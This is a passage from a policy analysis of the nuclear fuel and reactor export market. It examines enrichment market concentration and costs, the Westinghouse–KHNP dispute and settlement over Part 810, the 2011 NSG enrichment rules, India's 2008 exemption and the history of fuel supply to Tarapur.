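The American refusal to take new orders left later customers with few other suppliers, at a time when Urenco and Eurodif needed orders to justify their plants. Montange (1986), a lawyer who had advised the uranium industry, went further in *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* and argued that the closed order book forced foreign governments to develop competing plants. This gives the decision too much weight, because Urenco already existed, and the GAO listed the increasingly firm plans for both European ventures as one reason utilities had been slow to sign with the Americans.

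Both entered successfully. Eurodif's plant opened at the end of the decade and reached 10.8 million SWU a year, enough for about ninety reactors. Its owners were France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran.

Demand then fell far short of expectations. American forecasts had been about ten times too high, and by 1985 non-communist countries had 41.5 million SWU of annual capacity for 22 million of demand. The US Department of Energy, which had inherited the American plants, decided to write off $4 billion of its $7.5 billion investment. It also owed more than $1 billion for electricity it had ordered but not used.

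The privatised American company, USEC, still won about 41% of new long-term sales in 1998 and early 1999, against 31% for Urenco and 19% for Eurodif, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Those shares give a concentration index of a little over 3,000, about the same as today's. But USEC was still using diffusion, and electricity made up 70% of costs at its plant in Paducah, Kentucky. It closed the plant in 2013, went bankrupt the following year and continued as a smaller company, Centrus.

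The rules therefore did not preserve the position of the US, the original monopolist. It lost most of its market while pressing other governments to tighten the conditions of supply, and it lost its last large American-owned plant to cheaper technology. Still, the companies that took over belonged to governments that already had the technology and helped write the 1978 guidelines. China, a nuclear-weapon state, is the only country to have built commercial capacity on that scale since then. No country outside the NSG sells enrichment commercially.

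### Countries that were free to build and did not

If cost is enough to keep companies out, it should also have stopped projects in countries where the rules were no obstacle, and in the US it did so several times. Work on USEC's planned centrifuge plant in Ohio largely stopped in 2009 for lack of finance. The plant was estimated to cost $3.5 billion and would have produced 3.8 million SWU a year. Areva planned a $2 billion plant in Idaho and cancelled it. A venture led by General Electric and Hitachi obtained a licence in 2012 for a laser enrichment plant of up to 6 million SWU, but the two companies announced in 2016 that they were leaving the venture.

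Japan, a non-nuclear-weapon state with its own centrifuges, is a closer comparison for most recipients. It planned 1.5 million SWU of capacity at Rokkasho, but after long delays it had installed only about 75,000 SWU of its newer machines. Brazil aimed for the first phase of its plant to meet 70% of one reactor's needs.

Low prices discouraged many of these projects. The spot price, which buyers pay for prompt delivery, fell from $160 per SWU in 2010 to $60 in March 2016. Demand had dropped after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but enrichers kept their centrifuges running because stopping and restarting them is expensive. By 2021 the price was about $50. Macdonald put the cost of new capacity at $1,000 or more per SWU of annual capacity, and blamed the low price on overinvestment in the 1990s and 2000s.

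The enrichers built too much capacity and sold their output cheaply, whereas a cartel in the economist's sense would have restricted output to keep the price up. Whatever the reason there were so few enrichers, they had little power over the price for most of that decade.

Macdonald expected no enrichment in Australia, Argentina, Canada, South Africa, Saudi Arabia or Vietnam by 2040, because of both cheap supply abroad and pressure from other governments. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington group that opposes the spread of enrichment plants, published his study, and the State Department helped pay for it. One would expect a study with those sponsors to stress price, so his mention of political pressure is notable.

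### What one reactor or ten could support

Urenco has spent about $5 billion on its New Mexico plant, which produced 4.3 million SWU a year by mid-2026. That is about $1,160 for each SWU of annual capacity. The formula for a level repayment, *Kr*/(1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*), spreads this cost over the life of the plant, where *K* is the investment, *r* the interest rate and *n* the number of years. At 7% interest over 25 years, about the life of a centrifuge, the charge is roughly $100 per SWU. American utilities paid an average of $108.70 per SWU in 2025.

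The table applies these figures to a country with one typical large reactor and to a country with ten. The first estimate of the plant's cost assumes that a small plant costs as much per SWU as Urenco's. The second uses a rule of thumb from the chemical industry, that cost rises with capacity to the power 0.6, which makes small plants cost more per SWU.

| | One reactor | Ten reactors |
|---|---|---|
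| Yearly need | 140,000 SWU | 1.4 million SWU |
| Buying it at the 2025 average price | $15 million a year | $152 million a year |
| Plant at Urenco's unit cost | $163 million | $1.63 billion |
| Yearly capital charge | $14 million | $140 million |
| Plant with a penalty for small size | $640 million | $2.55 billion |
| Yearly capital charge | $55 million | $219 million |

The country with one reactor has no commercial case. Even on the lower cost estimate, it would have only about $1 million a year left for staff, electricity, maintenance and guards. With ten reactors, it would have about $12 million left on the lower estimate, which might barely be enough. On the higher estimate, the price would have to exceed $156 per SWU just to cover the plant's capital costs.

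The truth probably lies between the two. A centrifuge plant is a collection of identical machines, so its cost should be closer to proportional to its size than a chemical plant's, but the costs of licensing, security and design do not fall much for a smaller plant. Urenco also spent its $5 billion over nearly two decades, and the same plant would cost more today. Large new plants may cost less per unit of capacity. Orano expects to pay $5 billion for 7.4 million SWU a year in Tennessee, or about $680 per SWU of annual capacity, which would put a small competitor at an even greater disadvantage.

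This arithmetic assumes that a country enriches only for itself, but Urenco, the most successful company in the business, reached its scale through exports. The Netherlands has one power reactor, but Urenco's Dutch plant could enrich enough uranium in 2025 for about 36. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 and still has a plant large enough for about 24. Another country with few reactors could in principle export too, so the size of its own programme doesn't settle the question. It would need customers, though, and Urenco found its first ones when they feared a shortage. Anyone who opened a plant between about 2012 and 2021 would have entered an oversupplied market.

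The smallest workable plant has also shrunk. The private diffusion plant that American companies considered in 1974 would have produced 9 million SWU a year, enough for about 90 reactors of that period, and cost about $330 per SWU of annual capacity, or more than $2,000 in today's money. The World Nuclear Association considers centrifuge plants economic at less than 2 million SWU a year, enough for about 14 reactors. The cost barrier has therefore fallen a lot since the 1970s, but there are still only about three large exporters. Scale alone cannot explain this, so it supports the recipients' complaint better than the concentration index does.

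Japan and South Korea are among the few non-nuclear-weapon states that run as many as 14 reactors on enriched uranium. Japan is already allowed to enrich. Macdonald estimated that South Korea could have up to 3.5 million SWU a year of enrichment capacity in 2040, enough for 25 large reactors, roughly as many as it has now. South Korea also exports reactors, so it could offer fuel with them, as Rosatom does. Its obstacle is the lack of American consent rather than scale.

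### Profits as a sign of protection

If the rules shield existing companies from competition, those companies should earn higher than normal returns on their investment. In 2025, Urenco earned a net profit of €248.5 million on revenue of €2.09 billion (World Nuclear News, *Urenco reports order book at record levels*), a margin of about 12%.

Urenco's margin is much higher before interest, tax and depreciation. Its *Full Year 2024 Audited Results* (2025) gives earnings of €728.1 million on that measure, or 39% of revenue. But depreciation is a real expense in a business that consists mostly of expensive machines. The 2025 profit is less than 6% of what the company has spent in New Mexico alone, where it has only a quarter of its capacity. That is a reasonable return for a utility supplier, but well below what a monopolist would expect.

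Reactor builders have done far worse. The costs of building four AP1000 reactors in Georgia and South Carolina drove Westinghouse into bankruptcy in 2017. Areva lost €4.8 billion in 2014, partly because of its much-delayed reactor at Olkiluoto in Finland, and the French state put €4.5 billion into rescuing the group in 2017.

Enrichment, where the rules restrict entry, is generally profitable, while reactor building, where companies compete, generally is not. A recipient could point to this pattern, but it has exceptions that weaken it. USEC sold enrichment behind the same barriers as Urenco and went bankrupt because its machines used far too much electricity. Westinghouse and Areva got into trouble by promising to build new designs at prices that did not cover the cost, and tighter limits on their competitors would not have saved them.

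Profits are also a weak test when governments own the companies. Rosatom and CNNC together have 59% of the world's enrichment capacity, and both serve purposes besides profit. Russia lends cheaply to reactor customers partly to build political ties. A protected state company might use its position to win influence or keep a military industry busy, and neither would show up in its profits.

### Sanctions on Russia and the price of enrichment

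Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments have added restrictions of a different kind. In May 2024 the US banned imports of Russian enriched uranium through 2040, with waivers allowed until the end of 2027. CSIS explains the ban and similar European measures as an attempt to reduce the income Russia uses to finance the war.

The timing helps to separate the effect of these measures from that of the nonproliferation rules. The NSG last made a major change to its conditions for selling enrichment technology in 2011. Spot prices fell by about two-thirds between 2010 and 2021, while those conditions were in force or about to be, and then rose to $92 by March 2022. Because the conditions stayed the same, they cannot explain why the price fell and then nearly doubled. The *Enrichment Market Outlook* from UxC, a company that reports nuclear fuel prices, describes the move away from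 Russian supply as the most important event for this market.

The average price that American utilities pay has risen less than the spot price. According to S&P Global, it was $106.97 per SWU in 2023, $97.66 in 2024 and $108.70 in 2025. The average lags because it includes deliveries under older contracts, which Urenco said in early 2025 were holding down its revenue. Spot prices have continued to rise.

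Russia has so far earned more from the restricted trade. Nikitin and Gorchakov found that the US imported 400 tonnes of Russian enriched uranium in 2025, up 20% from 2024, and paid $1.03 billion for it, up 65%. The price per tonne rose 38%, but this overstates the change in the price of enrichment because it includes the cost of the natural uranium. In the European Union, Russian deliveries grew from 2.45 million to 2.735 million SWU, although Russia's share slipped from 23.6% to 22.6%, according to Euratom figures reported by S&P Global. Utilities may have been stocking up before the American waivers end.

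Urenco has gained too. Its order book grew from €14.7 billion at the end of 2023 to €21.3 billion two years later, and the company says it is expanding to meet the demand that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A different policy produced these orders, so they are not evidence that nonproliferation rules enrich Western companies.

But the two policies interact. Without Rosatom and CNNC, a Western utility has to rely on Urenco and Orano, and the index for those two is about 5,800. Sanctions would raise prices less if more companies outside Russia could sell. To whatever extent the nonproliferation rules kept other sellers out, they made the later loss of Russian supply more expensive.

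Higher prices and public money have already led companies to build new plants. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026) lists expansions by Urenco in the US, the Netherlands and Germany, and by Orano in France, where Orano is adding capacity of 2.5 million SWU a year. Urenco began building another plant in New Mexico in August 2026 without federal money. In January the US Department of Energy awarded $900 million each to Orano, Centrus and General Matter, a Californian start-up. Nikitin and Gorchakov expect Western companies to be physically able to replace Russian supplies within a few years.

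So even a start-up can enter the market when the price is high enough and a government helps. But all these plants are in countries that already enrich uranium commercially. General Matter, an American newcomer, has outlined plans to supply utilities in Japan and South Korea, with indications of support from the US Export-Import Bank. South Korea has been asking permission to enrich uranium itself. Prices and subsidies seem to determine whether anyone builds a plant, while the rules strongly influence where.

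### The market that nobody can observe

A full answer would require knowing how many sellers there would be if the same reactors existed without nonproliferation rules. A country that never tried to enrich uranium because it expected Washington to refuse leaves no cancelled project as evidence. In the capacity figures, it looks the same as a country deterred by the cost.

The rules also add to the cost. France equipped its present plant with centrifuges from a company it co-owns with Urenco, and China bought some of its machines from Russia. A country that cannot obtain the technology must develop its own, which can be very expensive. The US had spent $2.8 billion on its centrifuge programme when it abandoned the plant in 1985. The estimates for one reactor and for ten leave out this expense, because Urenco had already developed its machines. A country without access to the technology would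 have to add it, and would be right to blame the suppliers' restraint for part of the total cost.

A world without the rules would not necessarily have more sellers either. More governments might have built enrichment plants for prestige or security and run them at a loss. In that case, the glut of the 2010s would have been deeper, and companies that had to earn a return might have left the market to those with state backing. Buyers would have had cheaper enrichment for a time, but they might have had no more independent companies to buy it from than they do now.

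Cost alone would probably keep nearly every country with only a few reactors out of the market, unless it found customers abroad as Urenco did. The rules matter most for countries that could reach a workable scale, and South Korea is the clearest case. If the US consents, South Korean companies' willingness to invest their own money would be good evidence of how much the rules had held them back. The planned study of enrichment in Saudi Arabia will be a poorer test, because a government that wants the technology for non-commercial reasons can afford to run a plant at a loss.

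## How firms have used the rules against rivals and customers

Court records, contracts and negotiating histories sometimes show what individual companies did with the rules, which market shares and prices do not. These sources bear on two of the five claims in the recipients' complaint, that firms use the rules against rivals and customers and that exceptions follow commercial interest. The best-documented case is Westinghouse's attempt to stop two other sellers, KEPCO and KHNP, from exporting a reactor.

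### The licence behind the Korean reactor

South Korea learned to build its own reactors from an American company, Combustion Engineering, under a licence signed in 1987. A 1997 licence covered a later design, the System 80+. KEPCO and KHNP went on to develop the APR1400, the reactor they now export. Westinghouse acquired the American designs in 2000 and became the licensor. It maintains that the APR1400 derives from those designs and that the licences allow the Korean companies to use the technology only in Korea. KHNP says it developed its current reactors itself over 30 years and owns the rights to them.

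The companies first settled this dispute by giving Westinghouse a share of the work. Under a 2010 agreement, Westinghouse supplied all the main coolant pumps and control systems, and half of the fuel rods, for the four reactors at Barakah in the UAE. The Asia Business Daily puts the value of this equipment at $2 billion. Toshiba, which then owned Westinghouse, supplied the turbines.

The argument came up again in October 2022, when Poland was about to choose a builder for its first nuclear plant. Polish media reported that KHNP had offered the lowest price, followed by Westinghouse and then EDF. On 21 October Westinghouse sued KEPCO and KHNP in Washington. According to S&P Global's *US nuclear firm Westinghouse sues South Korean supplier over Poland reactor deal* (2022), Westinghouse asked the court to declare that the APR1400 contained American technology subject to Part 810, the US regulation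 on nuclear know-how. It also asked the court to stop KHNP from sharing technical information with Poland, the Czech Republic or Saudi Arabia.

Poland chose Westinghouse a week after the lawsuit. The suit is very unlikely to have decided the matter by itself so quickly, and Polish ministers had just discussed the choice with the US Energy Secretary in Washington. Three days after the announcement, KHNP signed a letter of intent for a different Polish site.

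### A private company cannot enforce Part 810

Because Part 810 covers onward transfers, Westinghouse argued that the US Department of Energy could hold it liable for what its licensees did, so it needed a court's help to stop them. This unusual legal theory would have given Westinghouse a right to block a competitor, based on a duty it owed to the government.

The court rejected the argument on 18 September 2023 in *Westinghouse Electric Co. v. Korea Electric Power*. Judge Amit Mehta held that "Westinghouse lacks a private cause of action to enforce Part 810", according to World Nuclear News' *US court dismisses Westinghouse case against Korea*. *Private rights of action in federal statutes*, by Steptoe, the law firm that defended the Korean companies, explains that Mehta found no sign that Congress meant to let companies sue under the Atomic Energy Act. The act leaves such lawsuits to the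 Attorney General.

The ruling did not settle whose technology the APR1400 contains. Legal commentators disagree about whether the judge referred the contract claims to arbitration. *Critical Analysis on the Dispute Between Westinghouse, KEPCO and KHNP* (Shin 2026), a South Korean law-review article, says he did. *When Export Controls Meet IP* (Cooley and Andersen 2026) says he never reached the question, because Westinghouse had told him its request was separate from the 1997 licence. It quotes the opinion directly, so its account is probably the better one. An arbitration over the licence was already under way in Seoul, and Westinghouse did not expect a decision until late 2025.

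Westinghouse had gone to court under a regulation meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, seeking to stop the export of a South Korean reactor to Poland and the Czech Republic. Both countries belong to the NPT and have all their nuclear material under safeguards. After the ruling, Westinghouse's energy systems president, David Durham, said the main dispute was about the use of the company's intellectual property outside Korea, which was a reasonable description of its interest.

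### The form that only Westinghouse could file

Westinghouse had another source of leverage, which the ruling left in place. Part 810 lets exporters send most reactor technology to the Czech Republic without specific permission, as long as they send the Department of Energy a report within 30 days of starting work. KHNP sent a report on its Czech bid in December 2022. The department refused it in January 2023, replying that such a report had to come from "US Persons", according to court filings cited by Nuclear Engineering International.

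In practice this meant Westinghouse, which was competing with KHNP for the Czech order. KHNP wrote to Westinghouse that it would accept the department's answer and expected Westinghouse to file whatever was needed. According to The Asia Business Daily, Westinghouse did not cooperate. Westinghouse could therefore obstruct its competitor by not filing a form, without having to go to court.

The department had a security reason for its position. An American licensor is subject to American law, so the government can hold it responsible for technology it has released abroad. But the department could have decided for itself whether the APR1400 contained American technology and then dealt with KHNP directly. Shin quotes a member of South Korea's National Assembly who said in October 2025 that the department had used a national laboratory to assess the technology. If so, it did not need to leave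 the paperwork to a bidder.

In applying its own regulation, the US required that the application come from a commercial competitor. The Asia Business Daily traces the approval requirement to the NSG guidelines of 1978, which give suppliers a say over some re-exports but do not require a competitor to apply.

### The settlement

The companies settled on 16 January 2025, and in June KHNP signed the Czech contract for two reactors at Dukovany. Westinghouse said the settlement's terms would remain confidential, and the companies have not published them. In August a South Korean newspaper printed what it said were the main terms, and legislators questioned the heads of both Korean companies about them. Shin reconstructed the agreement from press reports and parliamentary records.

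KEPCO and KHNP reportedly have to buy $650 million of goods and services from Westinghouse and pay it $175 million in royalties for each reactor they export. Their agreement runs for 50 years and then renews every five years unless both sides agree to end it. Westinghouse will supply all the fuel for Korean reactors in the Czech Republic and Saudi Arabia, and half of it elsewhere. If a Korean company develops a new design, including a small modular reactor, Westinghouse can check whether it is technically independent before the company exports it. An American institution would decide any disagreement.

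Critics in South Korea called this a "slave contract". The table compares it with what Westinghouse got at Barakah, using the reported price of the Czech reactors.

| Per reactor | Barakah, 2010 | Settlement, applied to the Czech order |
|---|---|---|
| Contract price | About $5 billion | About $9.4 billion |
| Work for Westinghouse | About $500 million (10%) | $650 million (7%) |
| Royalty | Not reported | $175 million (2%) |
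| Share of fuel | Half | All |

Westinghouse's share of the price is therefore about the same as before. The Korean companies also receive equipment for the $650 million, so it is not a fee. They lose the profit their own suppliers would have made, plus any difference in price. This loss is larger than in 2010 because South Korea has since learned to make the pumps and control systems it used to buy. The 50-year term, the checks on new designs and the closed markets are harder to defend as a continuation of the old arrangement.

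### The closed markets

Shin lists North America, Japan, the UK, the European Union and Ukraine as places where the Korean companies may not sell alone. The Blue Roof's *Secret Deal Takes the Shine Off South Korea's Nuclear Export* lists only North America and Europe except the Czech Republic. KHNP's behaviour fits both lists. It has left its Polish project, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *KHNP withdraws from Polish nuclear project*. A South Korean legislator quoted by Shin said the Korean side had also given up on Sweden at the end of 2024, Slovenia in February 2025 and the Netherlands in March. The trade minister called this a matter of choosing priorities.

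Cameco, one of Westinghouse's owners, has since come close to confirming part of the reported terms. In October 2026 the US and South Korea outlined a $120 billion plan for eight reactors in the US, six AP1000s and two APR1400s. World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026) reports Cameco's statement that the plan involved a "one-time waiver" of the 2025 settlement to allow the two Korean reactors. The need for a waiver suggests that the settlement otherwise bars KHNP from building in the US. Cameco expected each APR1400 to be worth about $2 billion to Westinghouse in licensing, engineering, subcontracts and fuel. That is more than twice the reported $825 million per exported reactor, though it includes fuel over many years.

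Economists call this kind of market division a cartel, and Shin argues that it could violate American and European competition law. Westinghouse would have a defence, because courts are more tolerant of territorial limits in a genuine technology licence. How strong that defence is depends on how much of the APR1400 comes from Westinghouse, which no court or arbitrator has decided.

The arrangement also hurts customers. European governments have largely turned away from Rosatom since 2022, so a European utility that wants a large reactor can now choose between EDF and Westinghouse. In Poland, the company that has left the market was reportedly the cheapest of the three bidders.

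### How much export control contributed

Nuclear Engineering International and The Asia Business Daily both describe a dispute between Westinghouse and KHNP in which intellectual property and export control are hard to separate, because both issues depend on whether the APR1400 contains American technology. If it does, KHNP owes Westinghouse a royalty and Part 810 applies.

They would have given Westinghouse different powers, though. Without Part 810, it would still have had its licence and its arbitration claim, and could have asked for damages and perhaps an order against further exports. The royalty, purchases and fuel contracts are the sort of payment a licensor usually seeks, and Westinghouse had obtained similar work in 2010. Shin objects that the technology's basic patents had expired, which would ordinarily make it free to use. But a company can protect trade secrets such as safety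 codes and test data for as long as it keeps them secret.

Export control mattered mainly because KHNP was short of time. KHNP could have signed the Czech contract and argued about damages afterwards, but it would have been harder to deliver the technology without a filing that the US government would accept. With an arbitration ruling due in late 2025 and a customer waiting, it had little time to hold out. The Asia Business Daily reported that KEPCO's president, Kim Dongcheol, told legislators that without resolving the legal obstacles "we could not move forward at all". KHNP's president at the time said he did not think the terms were fair but defended the deal.

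Intellectual property probably explains most of the price KHNP paid, and export control explains why it paid without waiting for a decision. Neither explains why some markets were closed to KHNP. Keeping a South Korean reactor out of Sweden or the Netherlands serves no nonproliferation purpose, because an American reactor there would be subject to the same inspections.

The American government was also involved. A week before the settlement, it signed a memorandum with South Korea on nuclear exports. In her statement as Energy Secretary, *Signing of the Settlement Agreement between Westinghouse, Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO)*, Granholm (2025) linked the two agreements and praised both the jobs they would create and their nonproliferation standards. This suggests that officials regarded the companies' dispute and the export rules as parts of one negotiation. Some South Korean legislators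 suspect that Washington pressured KHNP to accept particular terms, but this evidence does not establish that.

The U.S. government has since acquired a financial interest in Westinghouse. In October 2025 Cameco and Brookfield announced a partnership under which the government would arrange financing for at least $80 billion of Westinghouse reactors. Once it makes a final investment decision and signs the contracts, the government will receive 20% of Westinghouse's cash distributions above $17.5 billion, according to ESG Post's *Cameco, Brookfield & U.S. Government partner to advance nuclear reactor development*. It would then share in Westinghouse's profits while Westinghouse's competitors need its approval to export. Officials would find it hard to persuade a competitor that lost a Part 810 case that security was the reason, even if it was.

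South Korean companies may respond by buying a stake in Westinghouse. The October 2026 plan gives a Korean group an option to buy 5 to 10% of the company, though the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Korean government is negotiating to fund Westinghouse nuclear plants in the U.S.* (2026) describes the plan as non-binding. The group could buy at a 10% discount if Westinghouse goes public (Jo, 2026, *Why Korea's industrial giants want a piece of Westinghouse*). Owning shares may not give them much freedom. Lee Jeong-yoon, who heads a South Korean nuclear safety group, said Toshiba had no access to sensitive reactor designs even when it owned all of Westinghouse (Ko, 2026, *Korea mulls acquiring Westinghouse stake in US investment package*).

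The case is stronger evidence that firms use the rules against rivals than anything in the recipients' own papers. It also shows that the rules can hurt supplier firms, not just recipients. KHNP comes from an established supplier state with a vote in the NSG, yet it had to bargain with a competitor to use an American procedure.

### The 2011 rules on enrichment and reprocessing

With enrichment, the suspicion is that governments wrote the rule itself to suit existing companies. In February 2004, after investigators exposed the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network, which had sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse to provide enrichment and reprocessing plants to any country that did not already have a full-scale, working one. This was stricter than the NSG's existing promise of "restraint".

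Bush's proposal would have permanently fixed the list of owners, which would have been the best evidence yet for the claim that the rules reduce the number of sellers. The NSG did not adopt it. Canada, a large uranium producer, wanted to keep the option of enriching its own ore. France and others preferred criteria that any country could in principle meet. The US accepted criteria in 2008, on condition that buyers could not copy the technology. The members then argued over the details until June 2011, more than seven years after Bush's speech.

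Under paragraph 6 of the resulting guidelines, the buyer must belong to the NPT, comply with it fully, and have no unresolved IAEA finding that it has broken its safeguards agreement. It must follow the NSG's guidelines and have reported to the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls. Its agreement with the supplier must rule out explosive use, keep safeguards in place permanently and control any re-export. The buyer must also commit to agreed standards of physical protection and nuclear safety. It needs full-scope safeguards and either the additional protocol or, for the time being, a regional inspection arrangement approved by the IAEA.

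Several of these conditions reflect objections from states that had a vote. Argentina and Brazil, which opposed a strict requirement for the additional protocol, got the regional alternative. South Africa, which had once enriched uranium for weapons and was considering enriching it again for fuel, objected to limits on rights under Article IV. Turkey disliked proposed criteria about regional stability, which a supplier could have used against any country near the Middle East. The final text does not list regional stability as a criterion, though suppliers may still weigh other relevant factors.

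Paragraph 7 contains the black-box condition, which applies to any enrichment technology that was already working on a significant scale at the end of 2008, in practice centrifuges and the older diffusion process. Under it, suppliers should avoid sharing the knowledge needed to design and manufacture the equipment, and sell a plant only on terms that keep the buyer from reproducing it. They should also seek a binding promise that the plant will not enrich uranium above 20%. Countries may develop newer methods together more freely until they are ready to build a prototype. The paragraph begins by stating that every country that meets the criteria is eligible to buy, which was included to satisfy the objectors.

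Urenco already supplied its technology in this way. Its centrifuges come from the Enrichment Technology Company, which it has owned jointly with the French group Areva, now Orano, since 2006. The company delivers finished machines to Urenco's plant in New Mexico and Orano's plant in France, where the operators run them but do not learn how to make them. Governments had written these limits into treaties with the US in 1992 and with France in 2005. The 2011 rule therefore required almost no change from Urenco and Areva, but it barred any competing centrifuge seller in the NSG from offering more generous terms than theirs.

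The companies also took an interest in the policy, and Areva helped to fund a Harvard study of limits on enrichment and reprocessing transfers. Funding research on a rule is much weaker evidence of influence than drafting the rule. Governments also had their own reason to want black boxes, because the designs Urenco kept as commercial secrets could help a country build a bomb. Khan copied those designs in the 1970s while working for a Dutch contractor, and they became the basis of Pakistan's bomb programme.

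Supplier governments can fairly say that the US and France accepted this condition before it was applied to others, but those two countries depended somewhat less on the manufacturer than a new buyer would. France's national company owns half of the manufacturer, and both countries had enriched uranium by other means for decades. A new buyer could sell enrichment services but never centrifuges. It would have only the sealed machines and would depend on the manufacturer for replacements for as long as the plant ran.

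The 2011 rules thus protect existing manufacturers, whether or not they were meant to. But they are poor evidence that a firm used the rules as Westinghouse did. Urenco and Areva did not need to use the condition against anyone, because they would have insisted on the same terms in their contracts anyway. Even a seller with no interest in nonproliferation would try to stop customers from copying its most valuable product.

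### India's exemption and the promised orders

The first criterion in paragraph 6 annoyed India, which has never joined the NPT, because it excluded the country from enrichment and reprocessing trade. Indian officials believed that the exemption they had obtained in 2008 covered all civil nuclear trade. The US, France and Russia, all hoping to sell India reactors, assured it that its other nuclear trade would not suffer.

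Commercial interests were involved in the exemption from the start. The US-India Business Council, which represents American companies with business in India, campaigned for the deal in Congress, and the Indian government hired lobbying firms in Washington. The NSG agreed to the exemption on 6 September 2008. Less than two weeks later, William Burns, a senior State Department official, told the Senate that India had given the US a letter of intent to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of reactors from American companies, equivalent to nine or ten AP1000s. France signed its own cooperation agreement with India on 30 September, ten days before the US did.

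The objections within the NSG came largely from governments with no such goods to sell. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, none of which has nuclear power, were among those that held out for stricter conditions, such as an automatic end to trade if India tested another weapon. They gave way after India repeated its promise not to test and American officials pressed them hard. This fits the claim that governments support exceptions when they have a commercial interest in them. But the three governments are also among the strongest supporters of nuclear disarmament, and they may have objected for that reason, which explains the pattern nearly as well.

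The US also had a large strategic motive. The Bush administration wanted closer relations with India as a counterweight to China, and the nuclear rules were the main obstacle. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and was refused. But it offered no comparable market or partnership, and Khan's sales had ruined its record, so the refusal doesn't show which of the three mattered most. India's promised orders probably did more to win votes in Congress and support from France and Russia than to persuade the administration, which had already decided.

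The American companies then sold no reactors. India set aside one coastal site for Westinghouse and another for the General Electric and Hitachi venture, and reserved Jaitapur, south of Mumbai, for six French EPRs. By the start of 2026, nobody had begun building a reactor at any of the three sites. The only foreign company building in India was Rosatom, at Kudankulam in the far south. It had completed two reactors there under a 1988 agreement, made before the NSG required full-scope safeguards, and was building four more that the exemption allowed.

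India's liability law is one reason. In most countries, only the operator of a nuclear plant has to compensate victims of an accident. In 2010 India's parliament, remembering the 1984 gas leak at an American-owned chemical plant in Bhopal, gave the operator the right to recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment caused the accident. American companies considered the risk unacceptable. Russian officials also objected, but Rosatom had a site, a working relationship and the support of a state that would lend money and absorb the risk.

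The law was only one obstacle. Westinghouse and Areva were both in financial trouble during the 2010s, and the Jaitapur project met local protests and disagreements over price. In December 2025 India replaced the 2010 law with one that removes the automatic claim against suppliers of defective equipment. An operator can still recover money if its contract provides for it or if someone caused the damage deliberately. The new law also lets private companies own and run nuclear plants. Reactor orders take years to negotiate, so it is too early to tell whether American and French companies will now build reactors in India.

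Uranium companies profited sooner than reactor suppliers because their sales required no new plant and raised no question of liability for a supplier's reactor. Indian reactors had been running well below capacity for lack of fuel, and after 2008 India bought uranium from France, Russia and Kazakhstan. In 2015 it signed a contract with Cameco of Canada, which had cut off nuclear trade with India after India's 1974 nuclear test.

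The Indian case moderately supports the claim that exceptions follow commercial interest. Exporters wanted the market, India promised orders in return for access, and a poorer country could not have made the same offer. But Russia won the largest reactor contracts, while reactor builders from the country that did most to obtain the exemption gained nothing from it for at least seventeen years.

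## What buyers lost and what they got in return

Recipients who argue that the rules keep buyers dependent usually point to India and Iran. India stopped receiving American fuel for its reactors at Tarapur, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from a French plant it partly owned. India has the better grievance because the United States changed the terms halfway through a 30-year agreement, whereas Iran had cancelled its own contract years before France refused it anything.

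### American fuel for Tarapur

General Electric built two reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, which began commercial operation in 1969. The US had agreed in 1963 to fuel them. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told parliament that under the agreement the US would supply enriched uranium until 1993, India would use no other enriched uranium in the plant, and the fuel would be under safeguards (Lok Sabha, *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement*, 1981). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011) calls the agreement anomalous because other American cooperation agreements set conditions for trade without guaranteeing fuel.

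The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 ended nuclear exports, after a grace period, to any non-nuclear-weapon state that did not accept full-scope safeguards. India refused, arguing that a domestic law could not change an agreement already in force. Shipments, which had been running late since 1975, slowed further. In May 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to license two shipments, and a month later President Carter overruled it and approved about 40 tonnes of fuel. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, Carter (1980) told Congress that a refusal would let India claim that the US had broken the agreement and that India was therefore free to reprocess the fuel it already had. The Senate voted 48 to 46 against a resolution to block the shipments.

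The US approved no more fuel after that. The Congressional Research Service counts both shipments as exported, but Rao told the upper house of parliament in October 1982 that only one had arrived.

On the text of the agreement, the US broke its promise to supply India with fuel, though some Americans thought India was the party in breach. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a legal brief from a group that opposes the spread of nuclear weapons, made that case and warned that India would treat plutonium from the fuel as free of all restrictions after 1993. The US had also told India in the early 1970s that it understood their cooperation to rule out even "peaceful" nuclear explosions, and India set one off in 1974. These were good reasons not to want to supply India. But the plutonium for that explosion came from another reactor, Tarapur was under inspection, and the US kept approving fuel for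 six years after the test.

What India lost is harder to establish. In October 1980 Rao complained that late shipments had kept Tarapur below full capacity (Muskie, 1980, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter*). Two years later a member of parliament put the plant's output at 40 to 50% of capacity. Business India (1993) blamed an American embargo on spare parts for the decision to lower each reactor's rating from 210 to 160 megawatts, a loss of almost a quarter. The embargo was probably only part of the cause, because leaking steam generators also limited the plant's output.

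In April 1981, American officials suggested that the United States and India end their Tarapur fuel agreement amicably. India preferred to keep it, and in July 1982 the US proposed that France take over as supplier on the same terms. *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”*, a conference paper on the negotiations, reports that Washington had chosen France by late 1979, partly to stop the Soviet Union from gaining influence. The plan to change suppliers nearly failed. The Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982) records Rao's explanation that France would let India reprocess the fuel but wanted safeguards to continue after 1993, which India would not accept. The governments resolved the disagreement, and French fuel arrived in May 1983.

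France ended its supply in 1993, when the original 30-year term ended. Some Indian atomic energy officials took this as pressure to join the NPT, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993). China then supplied the plant, followed by Russia. Russia stopped in 2004 because other NSG members objected, but resumed in 2006. India lost electricity and spent decades looking for fuel, but it always eventually found another seller. Both reactors were back on the grid in June 2026 after a refurbishment that began in 2020 (World Nuclear News' *World's oldest operating nuclear units back on India's grid* (2026)).

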